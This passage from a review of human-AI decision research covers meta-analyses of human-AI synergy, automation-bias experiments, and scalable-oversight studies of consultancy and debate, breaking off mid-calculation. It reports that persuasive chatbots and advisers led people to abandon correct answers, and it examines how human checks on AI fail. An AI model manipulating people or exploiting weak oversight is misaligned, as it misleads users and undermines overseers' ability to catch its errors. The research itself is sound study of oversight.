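Newer models have not changed the pattern. The augmentation and synergy estimates are both slightly lower than before, but a rough test suggests that either change could be due to chance (p of about 0.1 for augmentation and 0.3 for synergy). Leaving out eight outlying experiments gives a synergy estimate of −0.20, still significantly below zero. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second replicates the first on new data, though the same team did both using the same definitions.

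Some details changed. Explanations are now associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). Dividing the work is associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031), which fits two of the three earlier experiments. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features were not randomly assigned across studies, so these associations are hypotheses to test in new experiments.

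Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI performed alone. In the other 88 per cent, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the AI's performance or made it worse. Peer review takes time, so the data don't cover the newest models. If those models beat people by a wider margin, it will be harder for a person and an AI together to outperform the AI alone.

### Why the bias tests seem to disagree

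Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, was clearly positive for augmentation in *AutoAnalysis* (p < 0.001), as it had been in 2024. But trim-and-fill, which looks for a gap in the funnel plot, added no missing studies.

Both results can be correct because the tests detect different patterns. Suppose half of 450 experiments are small and have an average effect of 0.7, the other half are large and have an average effect of 0.4, and results within each half have a standard deviation of 0.8. With so many experiments, the difference of 0.3 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). But most small experiments fall between −0.9 and 2.3, and most large ones between −1.2 and 2.0. The two groups overlap almost completely, so the plot has no gap and trim-and-fill adds no studies. *The Impact of Perceived Teacher Emotional Support on Student Learning*, a meta-analysis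 in education, also reports a significant Egger's test and gives the large variation between its studies as a possible reason besides publication bias.

The tests cannot show why small experiments report larger effects. Journals may have rejected small studies that found no significant gains. But paid online workers also benefited less from AI than other participants, and online experiments tend to be large, which would produce the same pattern even if no studies were missing. Until someone separates the two explanations, 0.53 may be too high, and trim-and-fill does not show otherwise.

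For synergy, Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.098), but it included far fewer experiments. In the example above, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.17 with 54 experiments instead of 450. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the synergy results are unbiased. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that any bias would favour studies that found gains, so the true average would be even lower. That is likely, though surprising failures of teamwork are also publishable.

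### Is the better partner a fair standard?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating synergy as the gold standard. Nobody can calculate it until the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. It measures only relative accuracy, so two poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Achieving it doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the time and effort required. If the AI is perfect, synergy is impossible, however sensibly the person behaves.

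Researchers choose the better baseline after seeing the scores, which also biases the comparison slightly against people and AI working together, because the higher score may be higher by chance. If people and AI truly perform equally well and 30 people work alone, this raises the baseline by about 0.07 standard deviations on average. The bias shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows, so it cannot explain a loss of 0.35.

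These objections make synergy a limited measure of a system's overall worth. It is still a valid comparison for someone deciding whether a human reviewer improves accuracy, because the alternative is to let the AI decide alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adopts the same standard, stating that well-designed assistance should let a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. It cites the 2024 meta-analysis as part of its support, although the combinations in that analysis performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

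The standard is attainable in principle because people and AI make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and an AI model 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. The study tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for choosing between the two answers, but even the best rule for each fell 0.3 points short of the better source on average. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which tested fact-checking, choosing by the AI's confidence did beat both people and AI.

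### Are the tasks too artificial?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answers, so participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The paper also cites an argument that even an ideal decision-maker could not have worked out the correct response in some of these experiments.

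Ten of the papers gave feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, with an estimated difference of 0.34 (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.69). Where the AI also explained its answers, the estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). These results agree with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback made students much warier of a chatbot with a bad record. But none of the studies in the reanalysis assigned feedback at random, and the estimate with both feedback and explanations comes from only 24 results.

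Many real jobs also lack prompt feedback. The pooled average could describe those jobs quite well but be too pessimistic for jobs where people learn the answer the same day.

More realistic tasks have produced some clear gains. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), annotators marked faces in videos. Working alone, they scored 94.5 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faces and false alarms. With either of two AI systems, they scored about 97 per cent. The systems scored 93.4 and 90.9 per cent by themselves. Because the annotators alone did better than either system, synergy would be expected from the meta-analysis.

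*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people and a language model managing stock together did about 10 per cent better than the better of the two alone. The result is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part (p = 0.0001). However, the study covered three fixed patterns of demand, and the p-value does not show whether the gain would appear with others.

### Rare, serious errors

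The most important objection for oversight appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper. A reviewer argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear unusual failures, and that average performance doesn't capture the benefit of guarding against them. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, can cripple a software system.

A human reviewer can lower accuracy and still reduce the total harm from errors. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, ten of them seriously, and a serious error does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer catches half of the errors of each kind but also overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions, causing 99 new ordinary errors. Accuracy falls from 99.0 to 98.5 per cent, so synergy is negative, but total harm falls by about half, from the equivalent of 10,090 ordinary errors to 5,144.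 If the reviewer still catches half of the ordinary errors but misses all ten serious ones, total harm rises slightly to 10,144.

The outcome therefore depends on how many serious errors the reviewer catches, which the pooled data cannot show. With the typical 30 trials each, 100 participants would between them meet about 30 errors from this AI, three of them serious. In reply to the referee, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that weight errors by their consequences, and added that augmentation suits high-stakes settings. Weighting errors is a good suggestion, but the point about augmentation does not answer the objection, because measuring augmentation means comparing the pair with an unaided person, which does not show whether the person caught any of the AI's errors.

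Existing evidence on AI errors in general is discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts? (2020)*, with more than 1,500 participants, found that explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with almost no net change. In the data of Shi and colleagues, people correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions that the AI model got wrong when they had no help, and 20.6 per cent when they saw a list of candidate answers from the AI. Per 1,000 questions, possible corrections fell from about 127 to 71, while overall accuracy fell by less than a point. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the conditions, and these were common errors on hard questions, so we cannot infer from these figures how reviewers would cope with rare failures.

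Positive synergy does not prove vigilance either. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 per cent of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60 per cent. An AI is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the AI otherwise, the pair scores 80 per cent and beats both, without the person evaluating the AI's work. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an earlier, optimistic result on overseeing language models. The benefit disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the person knows.

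### What this means for a human in the loop

AI advice improves most people's decisions. This has held for two generations of systems, even if the published gains are somewhat inflated. The finding justifies giving a doctor or caseworker an AI assistant where a person has to make the decision anyway.

The pooled results do not justify adding a person to an AI that is already more accurate than the person. In the decisions researchers have tested, giving a person the final say over a more accurate AI lowers average accuracy more often than not. An employer may still want that person for legal reasons, or to have someone answerable for the outcome, but should weigh those reasons against the lost accuracy.

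The averages also do not justify removing the reviewer where a single failure could be disastrous. Before relying on the reviewer as a safeguard, an organisation would have to test the AI with and without the reviewer on the same cases. Those cases would have to include enough serious errors to show how many the reviewer stops.

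## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and its remedies

Experimenters plant errors in AI advice and count how many people catch. These experiments show that wrong advice misleads many people, including experienced professionals. Explanations often increase agreement with both right and wrong advice, and they help mainly when they make the advice quick to check. Asking people to decide before they see the advice probably reduces over-reliance, but much of it remains. The sizes of all these effects are uncertain, partly because most participants see only a few errors.

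### The robot in the smoke

The best-known demonstration is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some of them, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly.

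The sample is large enough to show that most people follow the robot in this situation. If all 13 people who saw the bad guidance followed the robot, the true rate among such people is probably at least 75 per cent. But 13 people per group is too few to show that the robot's record made no difference. Bad guidance could have reduced the rate by as much as 23 percentage points, and all 13 people could still have followed the robot by chance.

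The main experiment's measure of over-reliance is a bigger weakness than its sample. The back exit was real, so following the robot was not clearly a mistake, and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a university study. Smaller trials came closer to testing over-reliance. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot that directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still obeyed. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers in all the trials followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 in the main experiment, 11 of 16 volunteers followed the robot, in trials that covered several kinds of failure.

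The same team got the opposite result online. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), participants followed a robot through a virtual office and then had 30 seconds to escape a fire. Of the 56 participants the robot had first led directly to a meeting room, 71 per cent followed it in the emergency, compared with 24 per cent of the 58 it had taken on a detour. The difference is 47 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 31 to 63, so chance is unlikely to explain why the live experiment found no difference. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports an earlier pair of virtual-maze experiments in which self-reported trust likewise fell by 53 per cent after poor guidance.

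The online participants had no smoke or physical robot in front of them. Just before the alarm, the researchers also asked them whether the robot had done a good job, which may have drawn attention to the detour. These experiments can't show which difference mattered.

Live repetitions are hard to arrange. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that they are expensive and that a fake emergency rarely convinces people who know they are in an experiment. A later live evacuation with 14 people, reported by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), was meant to model how people moved, not to repeat the original comparison. Designers can reasonably expect most people to follow a robot in a staged fire. The evidence does not establish whether a robot's bad record would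 make people more or less likely to follow it.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Wrong suggestions also mislead radiologists, who know their task far better than students know evacuation robots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

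| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Differences this large can be detected with a small sample. But they overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the benefit of right ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60 per cent alone, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

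The benefit of experience is less certain. When the AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than very experienced ones did (p = 0.009), but the difference between inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists was barely significant (p = 0.044).

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on research published in July 2026, describes a newer experiment in which ten readers judged 60 mammography cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39 per cent (five or six) with the tool.

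The p-value was 0.002. If the researchers used the usual rank test for paired data, that is the lowest value possible with ten readers, and it means every reader did worse with the tool. The readers were also experienced, with a median of 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that is apparently about the same experiment.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases the tool marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, and the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the tool, compared with 21 per cent alone. Their problem was therefore one of omission, in which they failed to look where the tool had flagged nothing. Dratsch and colleagues had found errors of commission, in which people adopt a wrong suggestion. A safeguard against one kind of error may not prevent the other, since readers can question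 a mark on the screen but nothing prompts them to question a blank area.

### Larger experiments

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,784 people, about a hundred times as many as in the first mammography study. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four of which contained a planted error.

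Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Everyone saw an AI suggestion for every table, so some of the missed errors may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than over-reliance.

Half the participants had to supply the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. As the researchers had predicted, they marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other half did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct AI errors. That is accurate but incomplete, because these participants also marked fewer correct suggestions as wrong. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ once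 the researchers controlled for other factors.

A designer who worries mainly about missed errors should still avoid penalising people for reporting them.

In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the task was to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the advice against a guide, the estimated rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 18.2 per cent for 702 young members of the public and 8.3 per cent for 236 US military cadets. (The paper's headline rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are lower because they appear to include trials with correct advice in the denominator.)

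This difference does not show that military training protects people, because the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52), came from one country instead of nine, and took part three years later. Neither group's switching differed significantly between AI and human advice, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary habit of taking advice.

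Together these experiments firmly establish that people follow wrong machine advice, but not how often they do so. The rate ranged from 8 per cent of cadets' answers to most of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings.

### When explanations help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Designers who doubt that showing people the AI's reasoning would help them avoid following wrong advice usually cite this paper.

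Experiments with other systems also found that people comply more when given a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained itself. In the virtual office, a robot that had taken a detour got people to follow it again by displaying the message "This exit is closer". That exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants did not check.

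Jones and colleagues provide a stronger test, because every critical answer in their third experiment was false. They randomly assigned 420 students either to discuss each question with a chatbot or to see a single line stating its answer. On the last question, each student had started out right and about 95 per cent confident. In the chatbot group, 42 per cent of students abandoned the right answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the single line. The difference is 25 points, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 17 to 33 points.

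The 25 points are probably more than an ordinary explanation would add, because the chatbot could answer objections and the researchers had told it to be as persuasive as possible.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) are usually cited for the opposing finding that explanations can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises the research on people as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a chatbot quotes the sentence its answer comes from, the user can look it up in seconds, but a fluent argument for the same answer may take longer to check than the question would take to answer unaided.

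Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers but few that required them to apply a rule, which fits this account. However, the researchers did not vary the explanations, and each type of error appeared in very few tables.

A radiology study hints at the same thing. According to a brief online summary of *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six radiologists showed automation bias in 36 per cent of cases with deliberately misleading output, and in about 17 per cent when the system highlighted the image regions behind its judgement. With only six readers, the true reduction could easily be much larger or smaller.

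It is well established that explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice. Whether they improve or worsen error detection on average is not established, because the effect depends on whether the explanation makes the advice quicker to check. The usual claim that explanations increase agreement without improving error detection is therefore too general. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that similarly found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

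### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy, "cognitive forcing", uses an interface that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by requiring them to record their own decision first. The standard citation for the claim that this reduces over-reliance is Buçinca and colleagues (2021), and *Trusting the Tool* also lists the reduction as a finding.

This approach makes sense because someone who has already worked through a case can compare the advice with their own answer and needs a reason to change it. It should be especially useful against errors of omission. If the mammography readers had first marked everything they found alone, they would have recorded about ten of the 14 missed cancers before the AI's failure to mark them could mislead them.

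They might still have deleted some of those marks. Jones and colleagues' students all answered first, but without feedback the chatbot persuaded 38 to 48 per cent of them to abandon an answer they were confident about. Kahn and colleagues' participants also answered first, and members of the public still switched to wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show how much deciding first helped, but they do show that plenty of over-reliance remains.

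Many studies of AI-assisted decisions use the two-answer design, which is a form of cognitive forcing. If cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, these studies underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's output appears first.

Researchers who test the remedy also have to report whether people still accept good advice, since those who have committed to an answer may reject that too. The remedy probably reduces over-reliance, given the experimental support and the plausible mechanism. The size of the reduction is not established, and an estimate from one task would be a poor guide to another where people are more or less sure of their first answer.

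### Uncertainty and silence

An AI system could also warn people about particular answers, or give no answer when it is unsure. Wu and colleagues cite two experiments on the wording of such warnings. In one, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers. In the other, expressions of uncertainty made people more likely to check for themselves.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, more than highly confident answers did. When the AI sounded unsure, participants more often moved against its position, often because they had misunderstood what that position was. The AI's factual answers were always correct, so participants who resisted them were mistaken, and the results cannot show whether hedging protects people from errors.

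Hedging also works only if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and hedges on 50 of them, and a hedge reduces acceptance from 60 to 40 per cent. People will then accept 50 errors instead of 60. If it hedges on only 10 errors, they will accept 58.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on personal finance in which some participants had an AI adviser that responded to every decision and others had one that skipped some. Skipping decisions made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did receive, and tended to make others less willing. The researchers attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own view, which people with a firm view are spared when the adviser skips a decision.

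The researchers chose at random when the AI stayed silent, and all its advice was appropriate. This design isolates how people react to an adviser that is sometimes silent, but it does not test over-reliance. If an abstaining system occasionally gave wrong advice, greater acceptance by self-described experts could be harmful. Some hedged wordings appear to reduce over-reliance, though the size of the reduction is not established. For abstention, neither the direction nor the size of any effect is established.

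### Too few errors to measure

Participants in these experiments answer many questions, but only those with wrong advice can reveal over-reliance.

| Experiment | People | Scored cases with wrong advice, per person | Share of all AI advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 | 24% |
| Mammography, 2026 | 10 | 28 | 47% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 938 | About 1 | 50% |
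| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | 4 | 40% or 70%, depending on the group |
| Jones and colleagues, third experiment | 420 | 1 | 20% or 100%, depending on the group |

The 938 participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment made 9,380 aircraft identifications, but the main analysis of automation bias used 870 of them. The rest involved correct advice, a human adviser, no advice or an image too obscured to check.

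Suppose an AI errs on 4 of 20 trials in a study of 100 people, half of whom receive a remedy for over-reliance. They give 2,000 answers, of which 400 concern wrong advice. If people accept 40 per cent of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, each person's answers are correlated. The 400 answers then provide only as much statistical power as about 270 independent ones.

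The next table shows what it takes to detect a remedy that lowers the acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 30 per cent.

| Error trials per person | People per group for 80% power | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 17% |
| 2 | 220 | 26% |
| 4 | 140 | 38% |
| 12 | 90 | 55% |
| 20 | 80 | 60% |

A team that entered all 20 trials in its power calculation would expect 60 per cent power but have only 38 per cent. Only estimates of about 12 points or more would be significant, so every significant result would exaggerate the true benefit of 10 points. Power is often even lower, because a participant who was already wrong before seeing the wrong advice gives no information about whether the advice misled them.

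Four trials are also too few to measure one person's vigilance. In this example, an individual's score would have a reliability of about 0.44, so an employer who used such a test to select reviewers would pick many of them by luck.

More participants would solve these two problems but would not make up for the narrow choice of errors. Detection rates in Beck and colleagues' study ranged from 31 to 82 per cent depending on the error, so a study using four different errors could get a very different average from the same people.

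At realistic error rates, the obvious solution of running a longer experiment takes a lot of each participant's time. If the AI errs 5 per cent of the time, a participant needs 240 trials to see 12 errors. At 48 seconds per table, the typical time in Beck and colleagues' study, those trials take more than three hours.

### High error rates, low stakes and short sessions

Most researchers raise the error rate instead. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three. This design let them compare how different failures affect trust, but few workplaces would keep using a robot that failed half the time.

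Frequent system errors in experiments probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Rare targets are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that cancers make up about 0.4 per cent of cases in North American screening and that readers are more likely to miss them as that share falls. Cancers made up two-thirds of the cases in the 2026 mammography experiment and half of those in another reading experiment, described in Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*.

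The error rate seems to matter less when people cannot tell that the AI was wrong. Beck and colleagues started some participants with three wrong suggestions and others with three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot's track record had no detectable effect when participants received no feedback.

A high error rate also favours suspicious reviewers. Beck and colleagues found that people with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. They also rejected more correct suggestions, so with a mostly reliable system they could easily score worse than people with positive attitudes.

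The effect of low stakes is harder to interpret. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and it had no clear effect. An average participant could expect to gain only about seven pence from this offer, so the result provides little evidence about how someone would behave if their mistake could harm a patient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, describes the evidence on time pressure, another feature of real work, as conflicting.

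Most of these experiments are also short. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the ten tables took about nine minutes. Wolczynski and colleagues found that, even within one session, self-described experts accepted less and less of an AI's advice when it commented on every decision, although the advice was sound throughout. A nine-minute experiment cannot show whether a reviewer would become similarly impatient with the system over months of mostly correct suggestions, or would stop checking it altogether.

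## Experiments on people checking language models

In the experiments described so far, most participants could have found the right answer with enough time and care. Research on scalable oversight studies the harder problem of how people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Most proposed methods use AI to help people check AI. Human judges have often been more accurate when they watched two advisers debate than when they heard from a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Nobody has firmly shown that judging a debate is more accurate than accepting the answers of a model that is usually right.

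### How the experiments work

Researchers need questions that participants cannot answer reliably but that the researchers can mark. Many follow a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions as well as they can, and the experts only score the results. In practice, an answer key usually replaces the experts. Some teams create the gap in knowledge artificially by asking about a long story that the adviser has read and the participant has not.

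The participant's task usually takes one of three forms:

- The participant questions a model freely and decides what to believe.
- The participant hears one adviser, who argues for an answer that the researchers picked at random and is therefore wrong half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway.
- The participant judges a debate between two advisers who argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method for AI in 2018, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

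### The first results

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment. Participants asked a chatbot about two sets of four-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes.

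| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |

Five people worked on each set, and the researchers dropped one person from each because that person scored so well without the model (84 and 89 per cent). The remaining four answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. Leaving out people who need no help fits the logic of sandwiching, but it also lowers the unaided averages, which would otherwise have been about 63 and 57 per cent.

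All four people in each group beat the model, but this is weak evidence about people in general. If only half of all people could beat the model, all four people in a randomly chosen group would still do so one time in 16. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, but someone overseeing a more knowledgeable system would not.

Two papers from the same year tested debate on similar story questions and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. In some rounds the workers also saw quotations a writer had chosen to support each answer, and in others they saw the quotations plus a short argument for each answer. Three workers judged each question, and the published dataset covers 1,472 questions. The quotations raised accuracy,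 but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

An obvious objection to this design was that nobody replied to anyone else's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and kept the best 16 of 32 judges. When judges had little reason to abstain, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8 per cent with the quotations alone. The difference was not significant, but a comparison within 16 people has 80 per cent power only for effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

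*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges could not read the story, but debaters could quote from it. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers, served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

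That p-value was calculated as if the 250 sessions were independent, although the same people and stories recurred across sessions. If this overlap amounted to a design effect of 1.5, the p-value would be about 0.10. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report checks that they consider reassuring. They also introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, so the two sets of sessions differ in who took part and how practised the participants were.

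With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points worse with debate to 11 points better, so a benefit as large as the one with human debaters is still possible.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and again hid the story from the judges. Debate helped human judges substantially, and making the debaters more persuasive increased the judges' accuracy. Making a single adviser more persuasive reduced accuracy, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

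### Two larger tests with no overall gain

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people who knew little about a subject could still improve on a model's answers. They wrote two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that it answered exactly three-quarters of them correctly.

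In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read the model's argument for each of the two answers, much like a one-round debate. Participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after the conversations, significantly below the 75 per cent the model scored by itself (p = 0.007).

Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, for a total of 192 errors. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of these questions. Per 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of the model's 25 errors but gave up about 13 of its 75 right answers.

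Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 12 more, participants had made a slip, looked the answer up, known it already or learned nothing useful from the model. In the other 40, about a fifth of all the errors, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from what it said.

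Participants who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 69 per cent. The preregistered test found no advantage for the arguments but could not rule one out. The sample gave 85 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (about four percentage points) between participants and the model, but only about 28 per cent power to detect a difference of that size between the two groups of 96. A rough 95 per cent interval for the benefit of the arguments runs from −2 to 10 percentage points.

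Recchia and colleagues found a more hopeful result in a comparison they made after seeing the data. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not (p < 0.001). The comparison rests on only 96 answers per group, but it deserves a preregistered test because the cases where the model is wrong matter most for oversight.

For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave them far more time. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The sample gave 90 per cent power to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points.

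People with the list scored 73 per cent and people without it scored 74 per cent. This null result is much more informative than the one in the first study because individual scores varied so little that the 95 per cent interval for the list's effect runs from about −3 to 1 points. The list therefore had little or no benefit on these questions. A better list might still help, since expert reviewers judged that only about 40 per cent of this one's suggestions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

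The freelancers took part in two waves. In the first, people with the list did significantly worse (p = 0.027). In the second, where each right answer earned a $15 bonus, there was no such difference. The bonus may have made everyone work harder, but the second wave had only 39 people, and the researchers had not planned to analyse the waves separately.

Searching for information online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and participants may have treated each one they verified as support for the conclusion.

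Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73 per cent on average. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. The researchers did not assign these ten at random, and ten people are too few for a precise average. Still, if an unaided person is right 73 per cent of the time, GPT-4 is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, then the person, GPT-4 or both will be right on 93 per cent of questions. People who saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research achieved almost none of that possible gain in accuracy.

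### Where Bowman's gain came from

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants clearly outscored their model. Recchia and colleagues obtained Bowman's data and examined how participants had used the chatbot. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when they sent more than one message. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset from Bowman's team.

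Recchia and colleagues see this as a sign of the simple strategy described earlier, in which people answer what they know and otherwise copy the model. The evidence is only indirect. People probably have longer conversations about harder questions, so these conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

A rough calculation gives the suggestion more support. Someone who scores 57 per cent alone on four-choice questions could know 43 per cent of the answers and guess the rest. If that person copies the model on everything they do not know, and the model is right on 57 per cent of those questions, the total is

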